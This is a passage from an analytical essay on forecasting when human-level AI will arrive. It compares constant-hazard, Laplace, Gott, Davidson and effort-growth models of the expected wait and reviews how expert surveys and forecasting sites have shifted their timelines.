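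In a made-up example, AI research alternates between ten-year booms with a hazard of 6% a year and ten-year slumps with a hazard of 0.93% a year. Any twenty-year period contains ten years of each, so its total hazard is always 0.693 and the median wait is exactly 20 years. But the chance of arrival within the next five years is 26% at the start of a boom and 5% at the start of a slump. The mean wait also varies, between about 26 and 33 years, so someone who heard only the median would miss these changes in the forecast.

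The example is contrived, because the cycle has to fit exactly into the median wait. It is mainly a warning against inferring a full distribution from one number. A second constant wait rules out such cycles. If the median wait is always 20 years and the wait for a one in four chance also never changes, that second wait must be 8.3 years, and the repeating factor would have to repeat every 8.3 years as well as every 20. The exact ratio of the two periods is log₂(4/3), which is irrational, so the factor must be constant. A forecaster whose 25% and 50% dates both stay the same distance ahead at every moment therefore has a constant hazard.

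### Seventy years without arrival

A forecaster who assumes a memoryless wait never has to change the number, but the wait so far can still be evidence against it. Researchers usually date the start of the AI field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If no machine of 2026 yet does the full range of human intellectual work, the wait has lasted 70 years. With a constant median of 20 years, the chance of waiting at least that long was 2^(−70/20), or about 9%. It was 4% for a constant median of 15 years and 14% for one of 25. If "twenty years" was the mean instead of the median, the chance was 3%.

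A 9% chance counts against a forecast but doesn't refute it. By the usual 5% standard, 70 years without arrival is enough to reject only constant medians shorter than about 16 years. But a forecaster who chose a constant median of 50 years in 1956 would have given the same wait a 38% chance, more than four times as high. The long wait is therefore evidence for the smaller hazard that a 50-year median implies, and anyone who took both forecasts seriously at the start should have moved towards that one.

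These figures also assume that someone kept the same hazard rate for the whole period. A person who adopted a constant median of 20 years in 2006 has waited only 20 years, and by their own forecast there was a 50% chance of waiting at least that long.

There is also a selection effect. People joke about human-level AI because it hasn't arrived, and they don't make such jokes about technologies that came on time. If a hundred technologies had each had a constant median wait of 20 years in 1956, about nine of them would still not have arrived today, and those nine would be known for always being twenty years away. Nobody knows how many technologies had such forecasts, but the more there were, the less surprising it is that one or two have taken this long.

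None of this tests whether the hazard was constant. We can infer from a single wait that has not ended that the total chance of arrival over the 70 years was low, but not whether it was spread evenly. The record is also consistent with a hazard that was near zero until 2020 and high afterwards. The case for a constant hazard has to come from what we know about how research works.

### Insight and grind

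Armstrong and Sotala say people expect AI to come either from "grind", meaning a great deal of hard work and money, or from "insight", an unexpected idea that opens up the field. They think people predict grind quite well, at least for projects they aren't working on themselves. For example, video games involve a lot of creative work, but their announced release dates are seldom absurd, though often too optimistic. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians rarely try to say when a major problem will be solved.

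The distinction matters for constant waiting times because grind leaves a record of progress. Someone halfway through a forty-year job has twenty years left, and ten years later has ten left. If the estimate is still twenty by then, either the work has stalled or the job has turned out to be bigger than expected. Many forecasts that derive human-level AI from the growth of computing power treat the problem as grind. Armstrong and Sotala point out that such forecasts work only if no new insight is needed, and that the people who make them often don't show that this is so.

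A search for an insight can be more like buying lottery tickets. If a thousand researchers each have a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of hitting on the decisive idea, the hazard is 5% a year, and a decade of failures doesn't improve the chances for the next. This holds only if the supply of untried ideas is practically unlimited. Suppose instead that there are a hundred candidate ideas, exactly one of which works, and that researchers test two and a half of them a year. The mean wait is 20 years at the start, but if the first fifty ideas fail, it falls to 10. Each failure shortens the expected wait, and a forecaster who kept saying "twenty years" would be ignoring that.

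The number of insights needed also matters. If human-level AI needs two, one after the other, each with a mean wait of ten years, the total mean wait is again 20 years until someone has the first insight, and then it drops to 10. If nobody can recognise the first insight when it comes, the mean wait declines gradually, to about 13 years after two decades without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala mention the possibility that any one of several insights would be enough, though they would want good grounds for assuming it. The wait would then stay constant. For example, four independent routes with a constant hazard of 1.25% each have a constant combined hazard of 5%.

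Mathematics offers a rough test, since it has many well-defined problems that seem to need insight. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, took 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 settled and 84 still open, and looked up when each was stated and, where applicable, settled. A constant hazard of 1% a year, or a mean wait of 100 years, fitted the data reasonably well. But three other families of distributions, whose hazards are not constant, fitted about equally well, so the result is weak evidence for a constant hazard. The list also leaves out many conjectures that were settled too quickly to become famous, which probably makes the typical wait look too long.

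Hisano and Sornette used their result to estimate a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Their figure matches 1 − e^(−0.53), which is the chance over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012, however, 41 of those years had already passed without an answer. If the hazard really is a constant 1% a year, those years don't make a solution any more likely later, so the chance for the remaining twelve years was about 11%.

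Armstrong and Sotala's example of an unpredictable insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The only thing they inferred about when it would be solved was that, given its age, it probably wouldn't be soon. On 20 November 2026, fourteen years after their paper, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

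Hardly anyone expected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt by Claude that still produced progress on a related problem. Scientific American reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus had put a proof in the 2040s as recently as July and in about 2035 just before the announcement. He cautions that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier.

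The episode supports the view that people predict insights badly, but it doesn't support a constant hazard. The proof depended on a method that did not exist in 1900, or even in 2020, so the chance of a proof must have been far higher in 2026 than in most of the preceding 167 years. People close to the work could see some of this rise. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz relates it, begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude said 0.05%, or roughly 0.5% a year, which is about what one would guess from the age of the problem alone. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest error was failing to consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

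News about one insight can also change the hazard for others. Within about a week of the announcement, the price of a bet that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, so traders were not treating the hazard as constant. Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% was too low.

Human-level AI also differs from a list of conjectures in how much the effort per problem has grown. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If the numbers of conjectures and mathematicians did grow together, the attention given to each problem may have stayed roughly the same, and a constant hazard per problem would be unsurprising. Human-level AI is a single target, and the people and computing power devoted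 to it have multiplied since 1956. For its hazard to have stayed at 3.5% a year, the chance that each researcher-year or unit of computation would produce the machine must have fallen as fast as the total effort grew.

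## Other beliefs about the arrival date, and how each moves the estimate

Someone who knows the hazard of human-level AI, and thinks it never changes, should give a constant waiting time, but hardly anyone could claim to know it. Most of the more plausible beliefs change the estimate as years pass without human-level AI, some lengthening the wait and others shortening it. A few keep the wait near twenty years for decades, even though the forecaster doesn't know the hazard.

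### A constant rate that nobody knows

Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard is constant but isn't sure what it is. Human-level AI might be easy, with a hazard of 10% a year, or hard, with a hazard of 1%, and the two seem equally likely. The average hazard is then 5.5% and the median wait is 18 years. If twenty years pass without human-level AI, the probability of the easy case falls from one half to about one seventh, because an easy problem would probably have been solved by then. This brings the average hazard down to 2.3% and raises the median wait to 54 years. The wait gets longer in this example because the forecaster has learned that the task is probably hard, even though research hasn't slowed down.

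If a forecaster believes the rate is constant but has any doubt about its value, the hazard falls over time. The hazard at time t is the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely each one is at that time, and it falls at a speed equal to the variance of those rates. The variance is zero only if the forecaster is certain of the rate.

The size of the effect depends on how much doubt there is. Statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown rate with a *gamma distribution*, which has two parameters, α and β. The mean rate is α/β, and the standard deviation is 1/√α times the mean, so a larger α represents firmer knowledge. Averaging the memoryless survival function over all the possible rates gives

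S(t) = (1 + t/β)^(−α).

This is a form of the Pareto distribution, whose heavy tail leaves a good deal of probability for very late dates. Its hazard is α/(β + t), which falls as t grows. To find the median remaining time s, we set S(t + s) equal to half of S(t). That requires (β + t + s)/(β + t) to equal 2^(1/α), so

s = (β + t)(2^(1/α) − 1).

The median therefore grows by 2^(1/α) − 1 years for every year that passes. In the table, β is chosen so that every forecaster starts with a median of 20 years.

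| α | Standard deviation of the rate, as a share of its mean | Median at the start | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 20 | 80 | 170 |
| 1 | 100% | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 71% | 20 | 28 | 41 |
| 10 | 32% | 20 | 21 | 24 |
| 100 | 10% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A forecaster with α = 10 could say "about twenty years" for half a century and remain nearly consistent with their own beliefs. But α = 10 is a strong claim. It corresponds to β = 279, which is what someone who began with almost no opinion would believe after seeing ten comparable machines arrive in a total of 279 years of waiting. Nobody has experience like that with human-level AI. A forecaster with α = 1, who is much less sure of the rate, should be saying "seventy years" by the end of the half-century.

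The long wait also favours the forecaster who was less certain of the rate. With α = 1 and a starting median of 20 years, that forecaster would have given a 22% chance of going 70 years without a machine, compared with 9% for one who was sure of the rate.

### As long again as it has taken so far

If β is close to zero and α is 1, the median remaining time equals the time already spent waiting. Two well-known rules give the same result through different reasoning.

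The older one is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any trials, every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + 2). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a study for Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to the 64 years of AI research since 1956. This gave a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. The median wait under this rule is N + 1 trials, or 65 years here.

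Davidson did not believe these figures. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so with one trial per year, it would have given human-level AI a 91% chance in 1956 of arriving within ten years. With one trial per month, the chance would have been 99%. A forecast that depends on the chosen length of a trial can't be a good summary of what people knew in 1956.

The physicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the second rule while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969. If nothing was special about the moment of his visit, there was a 75% chance that at least a quarter of the wall's life had already passed. The wall was then eight years old, so Gott was 75% confident that it would be gone by 1993, according to the online post *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*. The wall fell in 1989. The same reasoning gives a 50% chance that something will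 continue for at least as long as it has already lasted.

*How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, by the philosophers Monton and Kierland, shows which prior beliefs produce this rule. Before we know how old something is, we give each possible total duration T a weight proportional to 1/T. If we then find it at age t, at a random moment of its life, we multiply that weight by another 1/T, because any particular age is a smaller part of a longer life. The new weight is proportional to 1/T² for all T greater than t. The chance of lasting another s years is then t/(t + s), which is the Pareto formula with α = 1 and β = 0.

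They also check that the rule is coherent. If we apply it to a ten-minute-old geyser, wait another ten minutes and update the forecast, we get the same answer as if we had first applied it to a twenty-minute-old geyser. A median that grows by one year per year is therefore as consistent with the laws of probability as one that never changes.

Gott knew that his rule doesn't apply to a radioactive atom whose decay rate is known, because its age is then no help in predicting when it will decay. He said the rule also fails for wedding guests, who should not conclude one minute after the vows that the marriage probably has about a minute left. They were invited to see it begin, so they didn't come across it at a random moment. Monton and Kierland add the more general reason that even someone who happens to come across a one-minute-old marriage already knows a lot about how long marriages last.

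The same two objections apply to early AI forecasts. The Dartmouth researchers were present at the start of the field, and they knew that ambitious projects rarely take only a few months. Gott's rule would have given a median remaining wait of one year in 1957, twenty years in 1976 and seventy years in 2026, so a person who followed it would have predicted "twenty years" only once. The rule becomes more reasonable as the wait grows long compared with what people first expected, because the wait itself becomes most of the evidence.

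### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's alternative keeps the repeated trials but adds some general knowledge about how hard inventions are. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much research had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI, by which he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and as cheaply. His method needs four inputs:

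- the *first-trial probability*, or the chance that the first trial succeeds;
- the number of *virtual successes*, which controls how strongly the forecaster holds to that first estimate;
- the date from which failures count;
- the definition of a trial, such as a year of calendar time.

If the probability of success on the first trial is 1/γ and there are v virtual successes, the probability of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(γ + n/v). Here v corresponds to α. Laplace's rule is the special case in which γ is 2 and v is 1.

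Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AI with other kinds of project. He listed eleven ambitious scientific and technological research efforts that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures the list leaves out. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society, and how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open. He found none of these comparisons strong. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 per year, with a central value of 1/300.

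With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a median wait of 299 years as of 1956. By 2020, after 64 failures, the median wait had grown to 363 years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 4%. A forecaster with a median wait of about twenty years in 1956 would have needed a first-trial probability near 1/20, and by 2020 their median wait would have grown to about 83 years. In both cases, the forecaster should have predicted a longer wait as time passed.

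The number of virtual successes has the most effect on whether the estimate stays constant. Davidson considered a forecaster who starts with a chance of 1/100 a year and then sees a century of failure. With one virtual success the estimate falls to 1/200, and with ten it falls only to 1/110. He thought the second drop was much too small. A century of failure had only about a 37% chance under the original estimate, so it should lower the estimate further, unless we had many very similar projects to learn from. He therefore preferred values between 0.5 and 1, which are too low to keep the expected wait nearly constant. That would require firm initial knowledge of the yearly chance.

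The starting date affects the estimate less than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 9% for a 1956 start. Starting in 5000 BC gives 0.2% if every year counts equally. When Davidson weighted each year by technological progress, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the chance was 5%.

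The definition of a trial matters more. When a trial was a 1% increase in the total research done so far, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When it was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system, the estimate was 15%. Combining the three definitions, with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, gave about 8%. With less or more favourable inputs, the result ranged from 1% to 18%.

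These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson calculated that anyone who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should reduce the 8% to 4.6%. He deliberately left out what AI systems can do, so his method counts a year of rapid progress in AI as another year of failure to build AGI. That is reasonable for a starting point, which is all he meant to provide, but a forecaster today has much better evidence.

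Critics have also objected to modeling invention as a series of trials, since the chance of success is not the same every year. Ancient Greek inventors could have tried to make an electric light bulb for centuries without any chance of success. By the time Thomas Edison took up the problem, others had built dozens of working designs. Defenders of the method point to Edison's search through thousands of plant materials for a filament that lasted. A constant chance describes those few years of testing filaments fairly well, but not the whole history of electric light.

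Davidson accepts that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. He suggests starting the count later, or treating AGI as several tasks that researchers must all complete. He found that such changes usually moved the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, if the chance of success within the first hundred years stayed the same.

This is a good defence of his estimate, but the shape of the distribution matters more to whether the wait stays constant. In his version with two independent tasks, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the median wait starts at 239 years, falls to 231 after twenty years, and is back to 240 after fifty. It hardly changes over those fifty years, even though the forecaster doesn't know how hard either task is.

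### When research effort grows

So far the forecaster has been uncertain about the number of years needed. It may make more sense to be uncertain about the amount of work. Let E be the cumulative effort, and suppose that the same heavy-tailed belief applies to it:

S = (1 + E/B)^(−α),

where B sets the scale of the effort that the forecaster expected at the start. The chance of success per unit of effort is α/(B + E), so it falls as work accumulates. But if cumulative effort grows exponentially at a rate g, researchers add gE units a year. The hazard per calendar year is the product of the two,

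αgE/(B + E),

and once E is much larger than B, this is very close to αg, a constant. Each researcher-year becomes less promising in proportion to the work already done, and the number of researcher-years grows in the same proportion.

When α = 1, the chance of still having no machine is inversely proportional to cumulative effort, so it halves whenever that effort doubles. The median wait is therefore the doubling time of cumulative effort. If that is twenty years, the forecaster should say "twenty years" for as long as the growth continues, even though the same heavy-tailed belief about effort earlier made the estimate grow so quickly.

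Actual growth rates are consistent with a wide range of constant waits, not just twenty years. In the data Davidson collected, the effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, doubling about every 16 years. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4% a year in the two decades to about 2019, doubling every 6.4 years. The growth rates for AI research in his sources ranged from 3% to 21% a year, so with α = 1 the constant wait could be anything from about 4 to 23 years.

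*Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival* took AI research to be 65 years old and applied Gott's rule to calendar time, which gave a 50% chance of AI by 2080. Applying the rule to the amount of research instead, and assuming that amount doubled every five years, moved the date up to 2020. Human-level AI had not arrived by then, which shows how such an estimate can go wrong.

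One missed median date is weak evidence against the method, since half of such dates should pass without the event. The more serious problem is that the method would have given "five years" for decades. The post cites figures showing that AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995. If total effort grew at that rate, a forecaster who used the method in 1965 gave a chance of at most (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, that human-level AI would still not exist in 1995. Thirty years of failure should have persuaded the forecaster that the task needed far more work than they had assumed, which means a larger B in the formula.

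With a larger B, the estimated wait shrinks before it levels off. Suppose that effort doubles every five years and B is a thousand times the initial effort. The median wait starts at about 50 years, falls to 25 after twenty-five years and to 8 after fifty, and then levels off at just over 5. For the first few decades, the forecaster therefore predicts nearly the same arrival date.

A change in the growth of effort also moves the estimate. Suppose annual and cumulative effort have both been doubling every twenty years, B is small and α is 1, so the median wait is twenty years. If new funding then makes annual effort double every five years, the median drops to 11.6 years as soon as the forecaster learns of the change and expects it to continue. Ten years later it is 7.3 years, and it gradually approaches 5. If annual effort instead stops growing, the median jumps to 28.9 years and then lengthens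 by one year per year.

Davidson considered this kind of model and rejected it. He pointed out that if every researcher-year has the same unknown chance of success and the field grows exponentially, the forecaster is just as hopeful about the next year after a thousand years of failure. The example is rather unfair, because no field can grow exponentially for that long. He also objected, more convincingly, that the model with α = 1 and a small B gives every doubling of total effort a 50% chance of success, although we don't know even the order of magnitude of the effort that human-level AI requires.

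He therefore preferred to treat each 1% increase in total research as a trial with an unknown chance of success. If research grows exponentially, the number of these trials per year is constant, so the estimated wait lengthens, as it did when each calendar year was a trial. Growing effort can keep the estimated wait constant only if the forecaster knows the chance of success per doubling. That assumption is easier to believe over two or three doublings than over twenty.

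### Steps that people can and can't see

Human-level AI may need several advances in succession. As in the earlier example with two insights, the expected wait then shortens even if nobody can tell when a step is complete. With four hidden steps, each with a memoryless wait that averages five years, the mean starts at twenty years and falls towards five, the wait for the last step alone:

| Years without a machine | Mean remaining time | Chance of waiting this long |
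|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 100% |
| 10 | 12.1 years | 86% |
| 20 | 9.0 years | 43% |
| 40 | 7.0 years | 4% |
| 70 | 6.1 years | 0.05% |

The estimate falls quickly at first and then hardly changes. Someone who joined the discussion after forty years might think the forecaster had always said "six or seven years". By then, though, the forecaster should seriously doubt that there are only four steps, or that each takes only five years.

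If everyone can see the steps, the mean wait stays at twenty years until the first success and then drops to fifteen, ten and five. A forecaster who still says "twenty years" after researchers have completed two of the four steps is wrong, unless the work has revealed two more. In 1997, for example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and researchers who had thought that playing chess was a large part of intelligence learned that a program could do it with methods that were of little use elsewhere.

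Hidden steps shorten the expected wait as time passes, while doubt about the rate lengthens it, and the two effects can nearly cancel for a long time. Suppose there are two hidden steps with the same unknown rate, α = 3 and a starting median of 20 years. The median remaining wait is 17 years after one decade, 18 after two, 20 after three, 22 after four and 24 after five. Rounded to the nearest five years, these forecasts are all between 15 and 25. To an outsider, the forecaster would seem to be repeating a habit, despite being unsure of the rate and not believing that the hazard is constant. After 70 years without arrival, the median would be 29 years. The forecaster's initial beliefs gave about a 9% chance of a wait that lasted at least those 70 years, so the long wait wouldn't rule them out.

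### Beliefs with a deadline or a likely date

Many people who say "in about twenty years" seem to have a particular period in mind. If they are certain that human-level AI will arrive within the next forty years, and think every date in that period is equally likely, the median wait is half of the time left. It starts at 20 years and falls to 15 after ten years, 10 after twenty and 5 after thirty.

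Davidson accepts a flat distribution only where there is a good reason for the end date. He applied one to computing power. His model assumes that AGI is very likely by the time researchers use as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, an amount he put at 10⁴¹ operations. Each tenfold increase up to that amount is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI. If computing power grows exponentially, each tenfold increase takes the same amount of time, so the expected wait shrinks as time passes in this model too.

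The wait shrinks even faster if the forecaster's belief about the arrival date follows a bell curve. With a centre twenty years ahead and a standard deviation of eight years, the median remaining time is 11 years after a decade without success, 5.4 after two decades and 1.9 after four. A forecaster who keeps this belief becomes more and more confident that the machine is about to appear. Davidson, crediting Fallenstein and Mennen, considers this unreasonable, because five hundred years of failure should not make anyone surer than ever of success in the next year. In practice, people would abandon the bell curve long before then.

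I. J. Good's phrase "multiplied or divided by" suggests a different bell curve, on a logarithmic scale. If the wait has a median of 20 years and about a two-thirds chance of being between 10 and 40, the median remaining wait falls to 12 years after two decades without human-level AI. It then rises to 14 years after five decades and 16 after seven. None of these three beliefs supports an estimate of "twenty years" in both 1970 and 1990 without bad news in between.

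### Waiting for a sign

If the wait for human-level AI is memoryless, next year is the most likely year for it to arrive, which few people who say "twenty years" believe. A forecaster can avoid this implication and still keep the estimate at twenty years. Suppose human-level AI will arrive five years after some visible breakthrough, and the wait for that breakthrough is memoryless with a mean of fifteen years. Until the breakthrough, the mean wait for human-level AI stays at twenty years, and the chance of it arriving within the next five years is zero. After the breakthrough, the estimate drops to five years and then falls by one year each year.

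A longer lag concentrates the forecast further. If the sign has a median wait of ten years and the lag is ten, the machine has a 35% chance of arriving between 15 and 25 years from now, about twice as high as in the memoryless case. If the median wait is five years and the lag is fifteen, the chance is 75%. The second forecast is close to what people usually mean by "about twenty years", and it can stay the same until the sign appears.

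But the more precise forecast is also easier to refute. If the sign has a median wait of five years, the chance that it fails to appear for twenty years is 1 in 16, and with a median of ten years it is 1 in 4. Someone who has said "about twenty years, and certainly not in the next fifteen" since 1970 has either been extremely unlucky or been wrong about the sign. The forecaster should also be able to name the sign. Davidson, again crediting Fallenstein and Mennen, suggests that where a project has clear precursors, it is more useful to forecast when those will appear. We would have plenty of warning before a large city on Mars, for example.

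Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that human-level AI may arrive without a warning sign that people agree on. He gave two examples of leading experts who misjudged how close their own breakthroughs were. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people often say "fifty years" because they feel they don't know how to do something, and they can feel the same way whether the solution is fifty years away or two.

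He expects the same uncertainty to last until AGI is very near, because after each breakthrough people still won't know how many more they need. Outsiders are worse placed to judge the timing, which depends on what the best-informed group knows. He also described a panel of prominent AI researchers who had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was a score of 80 or 90% on a test that involves working out what pronouns refer to, where the best systems had scored 50 to 60%. Within months, a new result reached about 70%.

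Two famous surprises can't show how often inventions come as a surprise. People remember Wright's remark because it was so wrong, and Yudkowsky notes that others said flight was decades away when it really was. Fermi's case also suggests that people close to the work can see an invention coming. By Yudkowsky's account, Fermi no longer doubted the chain reaction three months before he achieved it, while most other people still had no idea.

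The model can include the difference between insiders and outsiders. Suppose again that the wait for the sign is memoryless with a mean of fifteen years, and that the machine follows five years after the sign, but the forecaster can't see the sign. The machine can't arrive in the first five years, so the estimate falls from twenty years to fifteen over that time. After that, the sign could have appeared five years earlier without the forecaster knowing, so the machine could arrive at any time. The mean wait stays at fifteen years, and the chance that the machine arrives in the next year stays at about 6%. If Yudkowsky is right, outsiders can still give a constant estimate, but they can't also say that the machine certainly won't arrive in the next five years.

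The table compares these beliefs. The numbers used for each give an initial wait of twenty years, except under the rules of Laplace and Gott. The table assumes that no machine has arrived and that nobody has learned anything else. Waits are medians unless marked as means.

| Belief | At the start | After 20 years | After 50 years | What the estimate does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known constant hazard | 20 | 20 | 20 | Stays constant |
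| Unknown constant hazard, α = 10 | 20 | 21 | 24 | Lengthens slowly |
| Unknown constant hazard, α = 1 | 20 | 40 | 70 | Lengthens by a year per year |
| Laplace's rule or Gott's argument | about 1 or less | about 20 | about 50 | Matches the wait so far |
| Unknown effort, α = 1, small B, effort doubling every 20 years | 20 | 20 | 20 | Stays constant while growth is steady |
| Four hidden steps of known difficulty (mean) | 20 | 9 | 7 | Shortens towards the length of one step |
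| Two hidden steps at an unknown rate, α = 3 | 20 | 18 | 24 | Dips, then lengthens |
| Any date in the next 40 years | 20 | 10 | Ruled out | Shortens by half a year per year |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 8 years | 20 | 5 | 1 | Shortens towards zero |
| Bell curve on a logarithmic scale | 20 | 12 | 14 | Shortens, then lengthens |
| Memoryless visible sign, then a fixed lag (mean) | 20 | 20 if no sign | 20 if no sign | Stays constant until the sign, then counts down |

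## How the same panels and people have moved their forecasts

Public predictions can change because different people are making them. Repeated surveys and personal forecasting records are better evidence because they contain answers to nearly the same question from different times. We can compare them by their slope, the change in the waiting time divided by the number of years between two forecasts. If someone says "twenty years" in 2000 and "fifteen years" in 2010, the slope is −0.5. A constant waiting time has a slope of 0, and a fixed date has a slope of −1. A slope below −1 means the predicted date is moving earlier.

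The passage of time alone never moves a coherent forecaster's predicted date earlier, so a slope below −1 means that the forecaster has had encouraging news or reassessed old evidence. In a survey, it can also mean that different people answered or that the question changed.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The British AI researcher Donald Michie published the 1972 poll of computer scientists in 1973. He offered them five answers: 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. The median respondent chose 50, but someone who expected to wait 30 years had to round up or down. If we treat the answers as upper limits and spread the people who chose 50 evenly between 20 and 50, the median wait is about 42 years, or until 2014.

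The next useful survey came four decades later. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2040 to 2050, a wait of roughly 27 to 37 years, and a 90% chance by 2075. If the wait were memoryless, the 90% date would be 3.3 times as far away as the 50% date, which puts it after 2100. The experts' 90% date was earlier than that, so people with these beliefs should have expected the remaining wait to shrink as time passed.

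AI Impacts then began repeating the same survey, which asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a related survey in late 2019 that asked about almost every task, a slightly easier target. The table shows the year by which each group gave a 50% chance of human-level AI.

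| Survey year | Respondents | Median year | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 (Michie) | about 65 | about 2014 | about 42 years |
| 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | about 170 | 2040–2050 | 27–37 years |
| 2016 (AI Impacts) | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 296 | 2060 | 41 years |
| 2022 (AI Impacts) | 738 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 (AI Impacts) | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |

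Between 1972 and 2016, the slope was about +0.07, so the wait hardly changed in 44 years. Because Michie's answer options were coarse, the slope could be anywhere from −0.11 to +0.57, but no value in that range is close to the slope a fixed date would give. If researchers as a group had a constant waiting time in that period, it was about forty years, twice as long as in the joke. The fit is loose, because it rests on three surveys of different people, and the middle one used an easier target.

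From 2016 to 2022, the slope was −1.2, close to that of a fixed date. From 2022 to 2023, it was −14. The wording can't explain the drop, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as almost identical to those of the two earlier rounds. But the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two and had about four times as many respondents, so some of the thirteen-year shift may come from the new venues. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also appeared between the two surveys, and such news ought to move a forecast.

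Wording has a far larger effect when it does change. The same surveys asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task, better and more cheaply than people. The answer in 2023 was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks, although the two conditions are close to equivalent. According to the news site DailyAI, the 2022 answer for occupations was 48 years later still. The slope between the two surveys is therefore −49 for occupations and −14 for tasks. Both waiting times fell steeply, but the size of the fall depends so much on the question that I would not read much into either number.

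The analysis adds more uncertainty. Respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose three people have memoryless forecasts with medians of 10, 20 and 200 years. The median of their answers is 20 years, but the average of their three curves reaches 50% only after about 25. An analyst who switched between these methods from one survey to the next could report a shift of about five years even if the answers were identical.

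All these figures are for whole groups of forecasters, but Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, so their wait had grown by eleven years in three years, a slope of +3.7. The overall date for the field had barely changed. However, the resurveyed group was small, and the change in its forecast was not statistically significant.

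The newest survey in the series dates from December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". If "sooner" includes the date of human-level AI, the forecast wait was less than 23 years by then. No survey in the series has yet recorded researchers' reactions to the events of 2026.

### Forecasting sites and panels

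Between 2021 and 2023, the median date on Metaculus for a general AI system fell from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033. The wait fell from 28 years to 10, a slope of about −9. The question requires one system that can pass a long, adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions and do well on hard written and programming tests. This is a lower standard than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, which is one reason the dates are earlier. The Metaculus median also mixes new opinions with old ones, because many forecasters don't update their forecasts.

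The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel surveys the same pool of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public in regular waves, so it is well suited to measuring how forecasts change over time. However, many of its questions concern narrower events than the arrival of human-level AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and concentrated on harms such as cybercrime losses. Sarma and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century", but this is a forecast about AI's importance and can't be converted into a date for human-level AI. The panel's most useful evidence on constant waiting times is its short-range forecasts, some of which have now reached their target dates.

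### Individuals who keep records

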